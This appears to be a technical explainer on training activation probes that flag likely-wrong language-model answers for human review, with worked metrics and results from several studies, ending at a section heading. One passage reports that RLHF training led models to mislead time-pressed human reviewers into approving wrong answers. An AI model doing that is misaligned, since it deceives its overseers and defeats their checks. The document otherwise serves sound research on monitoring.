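# Activation probes as an error filter: choosing which language model answers people should review

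## How a probe picks out answers for human review

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while writing an answer to produce a score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The people who run the model can use this score as an error filter by ranking the answers, sending the lowest-scoring ones to a person and accepting the rest without review.

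The need for a filter comes from volume. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, point out that without usable confidence estimates people must either trust every output blindly or review everything by hand, which defeats the purpose of automation. Checking a random sample costs less but wastes most of the effort. On a set of questions about company filings, Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that the open model Qwen3-8B answered about 70% correctly. A reviewer who draws from those answers at random spends seven checks in ten on answers that needed none, and reading a fifth of the pile turns up about a fifth of the errors. (Ranking by probe score raised that catch to 45%.)

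### Activations and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that vector until the model can predict the next token. The vectors at each token and layer are the model's activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector that passes from layer to layer the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

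That additive structure is one reason to try a very simple classifier. If the activations for correct and wrong answers tend to differ along some direction in the stream, a weighted sum of the vector's entries can detect the difference. The architecture doesn't guarantee that such a direction exists, so experiments have to test for it.

Wang's probe is a typical one. It takes the residual-stream vector h at one fixed layer for every token t of the generated answer, averages those vectors, and applies logistic regression to the average:

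h̄ = (1/|T|) · Σ h_t  (sum over the answer's tokens T)

probe score = sigmoid(w · h̄ + b)

Training sets w, a list of weights with one for each dimension of the vector, and b, a single offset. The product w · h̄ multiplies each entry of the average by its weight and sums the results, and adding b gives the total z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. Answers with low scores are suspect. The language model stays unchanged and computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication of two vectors per answer, each 3,584 or 4,096 entries long in Wang's models.

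The layer and tokens a probe uses are design choices. Wang fixed the layer in advance at two-thirds of the model's depth, which is layer 21 in Llama-3.1-8B. Radharapu and colleagues used only the last token and got the best results from the middle layers. A probe can also use the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced an answer, but then it can only estimate whether the model is likely to get the question right.

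Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the strongest signal at the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, moving the probe from the last generated token to the exact answer raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. For Llama 3-8b-instruct on the same questions, the move raised it only from 0.81 to 0.83. The method also requires finding the answer inside the text, which Orgad and colleagues did by prompting another language model. Averaging over all tokens avoids that step.

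### Where the method comes from

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on the features at each layer, without letting it influence the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured.

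In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two ways for a language model to estimate its own reliability. The first shows the model its own answer and takes the probability it assigns to "True", called P(True). The second, called P(IK) for "I know", adds an output to the model that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They retrained the whole model along with that output, so P(IK) is a precursor to the probe, not an example of one.

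Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, trained a classifier on a model's activations for 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, without changing the model itself. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. Its average accuracy on topics left out of its training was 71% with one language model and 83% with another. The training statements were all affirmative. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes later work in which classifiers trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, while linear classifiers trained on both kinds worked on new topics. Orgad and colleagues then studied a task close to that of a review filter, detecting errors in answers that models had generated freely, across four models and ten datasets.

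### Collecting and labelling answers

Building a filter starts with collecting answers from the model it will monitor. The probe's training data are specific to that model, because another model would get different questions wrong and have different activations. For Qwen3-8B, Wang used 6,105 questions from FinQA, a benchmark of questions that financial analysts wrote about the filings of S&P 500 companies. Each question came with an excerpt and a table. The model had to find one to three values, use them in a calculation and end its answer with the resulting number on a marked line.

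Every answer then needs a label, and three quite different things can go by that name.

A label can record whether an answer matches a known correct answer. Wang's grading program accepted numbers within 2% of the reference answer, allowing for differences of scale such as a percentage instead of a decimal, but rejected any with the wrong sign. Such labels are easy to produce in large numbers, but some are wrong. When another language model regraded 120 of the answers, it agreed with the program on 90% of those marked correct and 93% of those marked wrong, and Wang estimated the remaining label noise at 4–6%. The method also requires questions with known answers, which many real workloads lack.

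A label can instead record whether a human reviewer accepted the answer. To test their classifier on text the model had written itself, Azaria and Mitchell had three people check 245 sentences by searching the web, and used the majority verdict as the label. The three agreed 97.8% of the time, but all three marked as false a sentence saying Lima gets one hour of sunshine a day, which is true in winter.

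Those reviewers had time to search, whereas Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people only three to ten minutes to judge each output. They then compared people's verdicts with known answers. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards outputs people rate highly, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. A probe trained on hurried approvals learns to predict what hurried reviewers will approve, including the errors they tend to miss.

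The remaining possibility is to use preferences, where people compare two responses and pick the one they like better. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes on LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare other models' outputs. They used 10,200 human preferences and 12,700 pairs with known correct answers. For the preferences, the label was whether the judge had picked the same response as the human rater. A preference doesn't establish whether either response is correct, since people can prefer the better of two wrong answers, and in a matter of taste there may be no error to find.

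Acceptance and preference both yield human-agreement labels, which record whether a person, or a majority of people, agreed with the model's output. These are often the only labels available for open-ended work. A probe trained on them is a better filter when agreement closely matches correctness in the material being reviewed.

### Fitting and testing the probe

After labeling the answers, the developer stores the activations. Wang ran the model again over each question and its finished answer. In models of this type, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the second run gives the same activations that the model computed while writing. The extra run is unnecessary in live use.

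Fitting means choosing w and b so that correct answers get high scores and wrong ones low scores. Wang's version adds a penalty on large weights (ℓ2 regularisation). The penalty is useful because a classifier with thousands of weights and only a few thousand answers can fit chance patterns in the data. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features may overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless.

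Wang also gave wrong and correct answers equal total weight in training, although wrong answers were the minority. This keeps the correct answers from dominating the fit. It also lowers scores when most answers are correct, so a raw score of 0.6 from such a probe does not mean the answer has a 60% chance of being right.

A probe performs better on the answers it was trained on, so the developer tests it on others. Usually the developer divides the data into five parts, or folds, trains a probe on four and uses it to score the fifth, then repeats this with each fold held out in turn, so that every answer is scored by a probe that wasn't trained on it. One of Wang's benchmarks, TAT-QA, has 1,138 questions drawn from only 278 documents, so a random split would put questions about the same document in both the training and test data. Wang found that this leak inflates AUROC by up to 0.03. Keeping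 all questions about a document in the same fold prevents it.

Even with a clean split, it is unclear what the probe has learned to detect. Wang fitted the same probe to a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.625. Surface features of the text seem to partly predict errors, so a reported 0.70 is less impressive than it looks against the chance level of 0.5.

A probe can also use question difficulty as a shortcut. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe that compares answers to different questions can succeed by recognising hard questions, without any information about whether a particular answer is right. This can still help with triage, since many of the errors are in answers to hard questions. But question difficulty, answer length and the model's token probabilities are easy to measure, so a probe is worth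 using only if it adds information beyond them.

### Setting the cut and routing the answers

The last decision before using the probe is how many answers to flag. Users can either flag every answer that scores below a fixed threshold or set a review budget, which is the share of answers that people can check. If the budget is 20%, they flag the lowest-scoring 20%.

The obvious threshold, 0.5, can work badly. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier marked about 70% of the model-written sentences as true when fewer than half were. They set aside 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold. For the model's last layer, it was about 0.87, which gave 71% accuracy on the remaining sentences, compared with 62% at 0.5. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes with a threshold of 0.5 missed between 47% and 82% of wrong reasoning traces (the model's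 written working), depending on the type of failure and the size of the model. A review budget avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, but the number of checks stays the same even on a day when the model makes twice as many mistakes.

Flagged answers then go to a reviewer, who approves, corrects or rejects them, and the others go out unreviewed. The reviewers' verdicts can be used as new training labels, though they cover only the answers the probe ranked as most likely to be wrong.

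### Measuring the filter

A toy case shows what the usual measures mean. A model gives ten answers, three of them wrong, and the team has time to check three. The probe ranks them like this:

| Rank | Probe score | Answer | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | wrong | review |
| 2 | 0.21 | correct | review |
| 3 | 0.30 | wrong | review |
| 4 | 0.45 | correct | pass |
| 5 | 0.52 | correct | pass |
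| 6 | 0.61 | wrong | pass |
| 7 | 0.70 | correct | pass |
| 8 | 0.83 | correct | pass |
| 9 | 0.90 | correct | pass |
| 10 | 0.95 | correct | pass |

One wrong answer, at rank 6, passes without review. This is a false negative, and since there are three wrong answers, the false-negative rate is 1/3. The filter also flags one correct answer, at rank 2, which takes up a reviewer's time. This is a false positive, and since there are seven correct answers, the false-positive rate is 1/7. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which is 2/3 here. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the filter flags, which is also 2/3 and equals one minus the false-negative rate. Reviewing three answers at random would have found 0.9 errors on average.

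The literature does not use the term "false positive" consistently. In this report, it always means a correct answer sent to review. Wen and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that a person approves. Radharapu and colleagues appear to mean much the same, a wrong verdict that someone trusts, when they recommend probes for settings where false positives have serious consequences. Here, that error is called a false negative.

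Moving the cut reduces one type of error but increases the other. To catch the third wrong answer, the team would have to review six answers, which raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 1/2 and raises the false-positive rate to 3/7. Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the original miss rate of 1/3 and false-positive rate of 1/7 applied to 1,000 answers of which only 30 were wrong, the filter would flag 20 wrong answers and about 139 correct ones, so only about one flagged answer in eight would be wrong. At these fixed rates, reviewers spend a larger share of their time on false alarms as the model makes fewer errors.

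AUROC measures how well the probe ranks wrong answers above correct ones, without fixing a cutoff for review. Pairing each of the three wrong answers with each of the seven correct ones gives 21 pairs. The wrong answer at rank 1 ranks above all seven correct answers, the one at rank 3 above six, and the one at rank 6 above four. So 17 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC averages over every possible cutoff, including ones no team would use, so two probes with the same AUROC can catch different shares of the errors when people review only the top 20% of answers.

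Calibration is a separate property. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores near 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error, a common measure, sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. With two bins split at 0.5, the toy probe gives its four low-scoring answers an average of 0.26, though half are correct, and its six high-scoring answers an average of 0.75, though five are correct. The error is about 0.15, all of it from underconfidence. The Brier score, which Radharapu and colleagues used to train their probes, averages the squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It reflects both ranking and calibration, and lower is better. The toy probe gets 0.18, while a constant score of 0.5 would get 0.25.

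Halving every score in the table would ruin the calibration but would not change the ranking, the three flagged answers or the AUROC. Scores can also be fairly well calibrated but rank answers poorly. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired correct and incorrect responses, Radharapu and colleagues' probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had a calibration error of 0.077, about half that of the judge's own stated confidence, but its AUROC was only 0.58, not much better than random ordering. A team needs calibrated scores if it wants to review every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right, but if it has a fixed number of reviewer hours, it needs a good ranking.

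## The case for probes trained on human judgments

Much of what language models write can't be checked against a known correct answer. A meeting summary, a reply to a customer or a choice between two drafts can be bad in ways that no grading program detects, and the people who run the model find out only when someone objects. A probe can instead learn from human-agreement labels, which reviewers produce in their ordinary work.

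Predicting agreement is convenient, and it also helps an operator decide how to use limited reviewer hours. A check changes nothing if the reviewer has no objection, whether or not the answer is right, so the operator wants to know which answers a reviewer would object to. A probe trained on human judgments estimates this directly. It also covers faults of tone, relevance and completeness, which a correctness label leaves out. The argument is weaker where reviewers overlook errors.

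Researchers can test this approach on LLM judges, because public datasets record which of two responses a person preferred. They can check thousands of a judge's verdicts against these human labels.

### Scoring a judge's verdicts

Radharapu and colleagues prompted each judge to reason about the two responses, mention any doubts and then give its verdict. Their probe is a plain linear regression on the last token's activations, with the output clipped to between 0 and 1. Any doubts the judge mentions come before that token, so the probe can use them.

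Training minimises the Brier score, which in this role is called the Brier loss:

L = (1/N) · Σ (s_i − y_i)²

Here s_i is the probe score for verdict i, N is the number of verdicts, and the label y_i is 1 if the verdict matched the human choice or the known correct answer and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that a share p of people would agree with a certain verdict. The expected loss for giving it the score s is then

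p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when s equals p, so the best score is the share of people who would agree. (Training on the absolute gap instead would push every score to 0 or 1.) The second term, p(1 − p), does not depend on s and is largest when people split evenly.

The training set held 4,000 verdicts, half on human preferences and half on pairs with known correct answers. Both kinds come from a collection called PPE. PPE Preference uses real prompts from LM Arena, a public site where users compare models. Its responses come from 20 language models and cover 121 languages. PPE Correctness draws on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

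Radharapu and colleagues compared the probe with two output-level signals. For verbalised confidence, the judge gives a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with its verdict. For ten-sample voting, the judge answers the same question ten times, and the confidence is the share of answers that give the most common verdict. The table shows each method's expected calibration error, where lower is better, and the judge's accuracy.

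| Judge | Benchmark | Judge accuracy | Verbalised | Ten-sample vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | PPE Preference | 0.577 | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| Llama 70B | PPE Preference | 0.660 | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 32B | PPE Preference | 0.672 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | PPE Preference | 0.639 | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Llama 8B | RewardBench | 0.743 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
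| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.890 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.938 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | RewardBench | 0.923 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.192 |

On human preferences, the probe was the best calibrated of the three for every judge except Qwen 32B, for which voting did slightly better. Voting requires the judge to write out its reasoning ten times. The probe needs only one pass, so it uses roughly a tenth of the compute.

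Voting also fails when a judge keeps making the same mistake, because a unanimous vote is then little evidence that the verdict is right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated samples of one judge. For Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482.

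The methods rank in the reverse order on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 comparisons, mostly of chat responses, that was not used in training. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to easier material. Judges tend to overstate their confidence on all material, but when a judge is right nine times in ten, a rating that is almost always high is about right, and the probe's more cautious scores are too low. The researchers see this caution as an advantage in medicine, law or finance, because the verdicts the probe scored highest were right more often than those the judge rated highest.

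A simpler explanation also fits these figures. The judges were right on about 63% of PPE Preference pairs on average, and a probe trained on such material may keep giving middling scores when accuracy rises. In separate runs on the Llama 70B judge, replacing the Brier loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, reduced calibration error on RewardBench from 0.120 to 0.065 but raised it on PPE Preference from 0.037 to 0.164. So the good calibration seems to come partly from the mix of easy and hard material in training. A team that moved this probe to easier work and used a fixed threshold would send many correct answers to review. If the team instead filled a review budget with the lowest-scoring answers, the low scores would do no harm as long as the probe still ranked the answers well.

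The method also needs access to the judge's middle layers, and the developer may have to retrain the probe after any change to the judge. Developers without that access can use other methods, including some that use output-level signals to guarantee a minimum rate of human agreement.

### Why good calibration can leave errors unsorted

These calibration results are weak evidence of how well the probe ranks verdicts. Suppose 660 of 1,000 verdicts match the human choice. A probe that scores every verdict 0.66 has zero calibration error, because 66% of them match, but its scores can't help a reviewer decide which verdicts to read first, and its AUROC is 0.5. A second probe scores half the verdicts 0.90 and the other half 0.42, and the share of matches in each half equals the score. Its calibration error is also zero, but its AUROC is 0.77. A reviewer who reads the low-scoring half finds 290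 of the 340 mismatches, compared with about 170 in a random half.

The second probe does have a better Brier loss than the constant one, 0.167 against 0.224. But a probe can only sort answers as well as the activations allow. Where they carry little information about a verdict, the probe minimises its loss by predicting close to the average, which makes its predictions well calibrated but nearly useless for choosing what to review.

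On JudgeBench, which Radharapu and colleagues' probe hadn't seen in training, the probe had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.71 across seven judges. It was the best of eleven methods for five of them, but it beat verbalised confidence by only 0.002 to 0.020 for those five, and for GPT-OSS 20B it was 0.024 behind. Verbalised confidence takes only a few extra tokens and needs no access to activations or training labels. On this evidence, the probe's main benefit is that its scores are calibrated, and it adds little to the ordering of the review queue.

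### Predicting the human choice itself

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes to predict which response the person preferred, so that the probe's choice could both reveal the judge's bad verdict and replace it.

The main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the response that looks better on the surface is the worse one. Fifty open-weight judges compared each pair in both orders, and the results were averaged to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. The verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, and 72% of the judges fell below chance. On an easier split, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%.

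To build the probe, Mukherjee and Sitaram took the residual stream at the point where the judge gives its verdict, compressed it to 48 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to the human labels. On held-out pairs, the probe chose the response people preferred 84.6% of the time.

Length explains a good deal of this. On these pairs, the rule "prefer the shorter response" scores 0.799. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed what nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could explain, and retrained the probe. It still scored 0.686, compared with 0.507 when the same procedure was run with shuffled labels. They also tested a subset of pairs balanced for length, where the probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts 0.482. Unless some other surface feature explains the rest, the activations contained information about the human choice that the verdicts didn't reflect. The result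 doesn't show that the judges used this information to reach their verdicts, and Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that it does.

The probe needs few labels. With 256 human judgments for each combination of judge and benchmark, a smaller version with 41 parameters averaged 0.682 over six judges and four benchmarks. The raw verdicts averaged 0.568, a majority of five votes averaged 0.581, and prompting the judge to ignore length and position averaged 0.617.

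To flag likely errors, the system measures how far the probe's output lies from 0.5. If the distance is below a threshold, a person decides. Otherwise the system accepts the probe's choice. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared this distance with the judge's verdict margin, how strongly the judge's output favours one option over the other. For each signal, they accepted the most confident items first, tracked accuracy as they accepted more, and averaged the accuracy over the whole range. The last two columns of the table show that average. The length-only column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two responses.

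| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Probe | Selected by verdict margin | Selected by probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 | 0.744 | 0.921 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 | 0.431 | 0.822 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.939 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.823 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 | 0.667 | 0.671 |
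| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 | 0.567 | 0.555 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 | 0.677 | 0.697 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 | 0.622 | 0.592 |

On LLMBar the verdict margin is misleading, because the judges tend to be most confident where they are wrong. Probe confidence scores 0.822 against the margin's 0.431, but most of that gap seems to come from the probe choosing the right response more often, and only a little from ranking the pairs better by confidence. The 41-parameter probe picks the right response on 0.758 of these pairs when it decides all of them. Across the eight benchmarks, putting the most confident items first added between 0.02 and 0.09 to average accuracy, compared with no selection.

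Mukherjee and Sitaram also tried a rule that lets the system decide alone only where at least 90% of its choices match the human labels. Under this rule, it decided all of RewardBench 2, 88% of the easy RewardBench set, and none of the hard subjective sets. They consider this the right behaviour because the system leaves decisions to people where automation is least reliable. But the filter would have saved no reviewing on subjective work, where human-agreement labels have the best claim to be the right target.

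The probe's advantage over the raw verdict correlates closely with the length-only column (rank correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest fitting a length-only classifier first and using a probe only if the classifier scores above about 0.75, a rule of thumb drawn from these eight benchmarks. When judges rated each response on its own against a rubric, the probe had no advantage.

Better judges may also need less of this help. Yang and colleagues found that GLM-5.1, a more recent model than most in the panel of 50, had an accuracy of 0.900 on 419 LLMBar pairs. That set includes the benchmark's easier pairs, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.846, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from weaker judges.

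### How far people agree with each other

A probe can't predict human judgments perfectly if people judge the same answer differently. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats each yes-or-no label as a draw from a population in which a share p would say yes, so the labels have a variance of p(1 − p). No score can bring the expected Brier loss below this variance. If 70% of reviewers would accept an answer, a perfect probe gives it a score of 0.7, but the other 30% would still reject it.

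The agreement rate between two people is a first estimate of the ceiling on a probe's agreement with human labels, but it can be too low. On MT-Bench, two people agree 0.646 of the time, yet Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe matched the human labels on 0.756 of pairs. This is possible because a probe can match the majority on every pair, whereas either of two people may be in the minority. If, on every pair, 77% of people favour the same response, two random people agree 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65 of the time, but a probe that always picks the popular response agrees with a random person 0.77 of the time. If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, with the same overall agreement rate, the best a probe can do is about 0.65. An agreement rate of 0.646 therefore puts the ceiling between 0.65 and 0.77, depending on how the disagreement is spread.

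Yang and colleagues compared judges with people on two datasets using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, kappa was 0.920 between people and 0.753 between the best judge and people. Most of that judge's mismatches are therefore probably real errors that a filter could detect. On Judge's Verdict, a set of 200 graded technical answers, kappa was only 0.562 between people and 0.620 between the best judge and people. A probe trained to predict the remaining mismatches there would learn mostly from noise. Before building a filter, a team can make the same comparison by having two people independently label a few hundred answers.

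Whose judgment the labels record also matters. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), three annotators and OpenAI's o3 model marked whether captions matched images. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.68 between pairs of annotators and 0.57 to 0.61 between o3 and each annotator. According to the paper, comparing a model with the annotators' majority vote makes agreement look higher than it is with any one person. A probe tested on majority labels will therefore tend to look better in the test than it does to the single reviewer who receives the flagged answers.

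### Error or disagreement

Suppose a probe gives 100 answers a score of 0.5, and reviewers object to 50 of them. Perhaps 50 are plainly wrong and 50 plainly right, and the probe doesn't separate them. Or perhaps people disagree about all 100, and other reviewers would have objected to a different 50. The probe is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but review catches 50 errors in the first, while in the second it replaces one defensible answer with another, depending on who the reviewers are.

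Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tried to measure how much model–human disagreement is of the second kind. The three, all doctoral students, and 13 language models independently classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. For each text, they set one person aside and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models matched the third person on about 89% of the texts that the other two agreed on and 66% of the texts that they disagreed on. Many mismatches therefore occur on texts that people also dispute. But even when the other two people agreed, about one comparison in nine was a mismatch, and Nakamura and colleagues point out that a mismatch alone can't show whether the model is wrong, the human label is wrong or the text allows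 both readings.

Some of the disagreement came from vague instructions. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale. Most of the recent models also agreed better with people, though two smaller ones agreed less with the longer instructions. This is a reason to settle the reviewing rules before training a probe on reviewers' verdicts. Otherwise the probe uses part of its capacity to predict how reviewers will interpret an unclear rule.

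Activations might help separate contested answers from wrong ones. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used 421 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered for other researchers. They measured how widely people's answers spread over the four options and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict that spread from the last token's activations. In Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the best layer's predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the human figures. The best measure based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.32, but the comparison favors the probe because only the probe was trained on human data. The probes predicted the spread of answers across the group better than they predicted average response time, which is a sign of individual hesitation.

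Output probabilities carry some of the same information. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) grouped texts by how strongly a model favoured one label. On BABE, a dataset of sentences labelled for media bias, people agreed more on the texts where the model favoured one label more strongly. This held for two of the three models tested, and the pattern was less regular on a second dataset.

A second probe could in principle run alongside the first and predict how much people would disagree about an answer. An answer with a low agreement score and little expected disagreement would go to a reviewer as a likely error, while one with high expected disagreement would go to whoever sets the reviewing rules. Moore and colleagues' results support only part of this plan. Their questions were short and had right answers, so a wide spread of responses mostly meant that people didn't know the answer, not that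 they had good reasons to disagree. A correlation of 0.6 also accounts for only about a third of the variation. A more dependable check is to give some of the low-scoring answers to two reviewers who can't see each other's verdicts. If both object to most of them, the first probe is finding errors, but if they often disagree, it is finding questions that the reviewing rules haven't settled.

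## The case for ranking answers by a probe

When a question has one correct number as its answer, reviewers have little to disagree about, and a low probe score is either a useful warning or a false alarm. Such questions also allow a harder test, which is whether the probe finds errors that the model's output doesn't reveal. Access to activations is worthwhile only if it does, and most of the evidence that it does comes from Wang's study of financial question answering.

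### Errors that a model repeats

Suppose a question asks how much a company's revenue grew in 2018, and the model copies a figure from the wrong column of the table. Once it has written the first digit, the rest are easy to predict, and the arithmetic that follows is correct. A second attempt may well repeat the mistake. The answer would then have high token probabilities and match the repeated attempt, even though it is wrong.

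Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* that a model's final step discards information because it reduces the activations to a probability for each possible next token. If the activations differ when the model has picked a doubtful column, a probe could use that difference even when the output shows none.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the correct knowledge. In the cases they studied, a model could answer a question correctly again and again, then give a wrong answer with high certainty after a trivial change to the prompt. Wang started from this finding and asked whether a probe can identify such answers.

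In the test, three open models from different developers (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) answered questions from FinQA and TAT-QA. The TAT-QA questions are shorter and often only require finding a figure in a table. Wang kept questions whose reference answer is a bare number and whose context fits in 2,800 tokens, which left 98% of FinQA and 68% of TAT-QA. The models reasoned step by step and always chose the most likely next token, so each model gave a single answer to each question for the grading program to mark.

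To measure confidence, Wang had the model answer the question eight more times with random sampling, and counted how many of the new answers a_i matched the original a_0:

c = (1/8) · Σ match(a_i, a_0)

Here match is 1 if two numbers agree within the grading program's tolerance and 0 if they don't. An answer is "confident" if all eight match and "unsure" otherwise. To save compute, Wang resampled every wrong answer but only 1,500 of the correct ones on FinQA and 400 on TAT-QA. Wang then weighted the sampled correct answers to represent all the correct answers. For Qwen3-8B on FinQA, each sampled correct answer counts almost three times.

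The table breaks down the FinQA answers. The last column, calculated from Wang's counts, gives the share of each model's errors that are confident-wrong.

| Model | Confident, correct | Confident, wrong | Unsure, correct | Unsure, wrong | Share of errors that are confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% | 44% |

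Self-consistency can't rank the confident answers against each other, because they all score 1. Most of Qwen3-8B's errors have this score, so they are tied with the answers that look safest. Only about one in eight of Llama-3.1-8B's errors do, because its sampled answers disagree on most of the questions it gets wrong. On TAT-QA, which is easier, confident but wrong answers make up 4–7% of the total for all three models.

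The problem also occurs outside finance. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) examined systems that retrieve documents before answering. In the version that searches text passages, at most 41% of the errors showed any disagreement across five samples, so no method that relies on disagreement could have caught more than that. Even with 20 samples, 68% of errors showed no disagreement on one dataset of questions that combine facts from several articles.

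Larger models may not solve this problem either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples stayed level or rose slightly with size. If newer models follow the same pattern, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that resampling misses.

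### How the probe ranks all the answers

Wang compared the probe with two kinds of output-level signal that take little compute. The first is token log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Wang computed three scores from it, which are the average over the whole answer, the average over the final line, and the lowest value in the final line. The second signal is P(True), which takes one extra pass through the model. Self-consistency needs eight extra answers, so Wang reports it for reference only. The table gives the AUROC over all answers, and each row uses the best of the three log-probability scores.

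| Benchmark | Model | Log-probability | P(True) | Self-consistency | Probe | Probe plus cheap signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.651 | 0.786 | 0.794 |
| FinQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.705 | 0.703 | 0.820 | 0.764 | 0.792 |
| FinQA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.651 | 0.657 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.796 |
| TAT-QA | Qwen3-8B | 0.649 | 0.725 | 0.689 | 0.732 | 0.752 |
| TAT-QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 0.726 | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.781 |
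| TAT-QA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.588 | 0.696 | 0.770 | 0.733 | 0.714 |

The probe scores between 0.73 and 0.79 and beats both low-compute signals in every row. On FinQA, its lead over the better of the two signals ranges from 0.06 to 0.12. On TAT-QA, the lead is at most 0.04, and for Qwen3-8B it is under 0.01. Adding those signals to the probe helps in five of six rows, most for Llama-3.1-8B, whose output was already informative.

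Self-consistency beats the probe on Llama-3.1-8B by 0.06 on FinQA and 0.09 on TAT-QA, and it also beats the probe on Gemma-2-9B on TAT-QA. Wang rules it out solely because it is too expensive for production. But the paper's own example is an investor who loses millions of dollars over a misread line in a balance sheet, and someone facing losses on that scale can probably afford eight more answers from a small model.

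### How it ranks the confident ones

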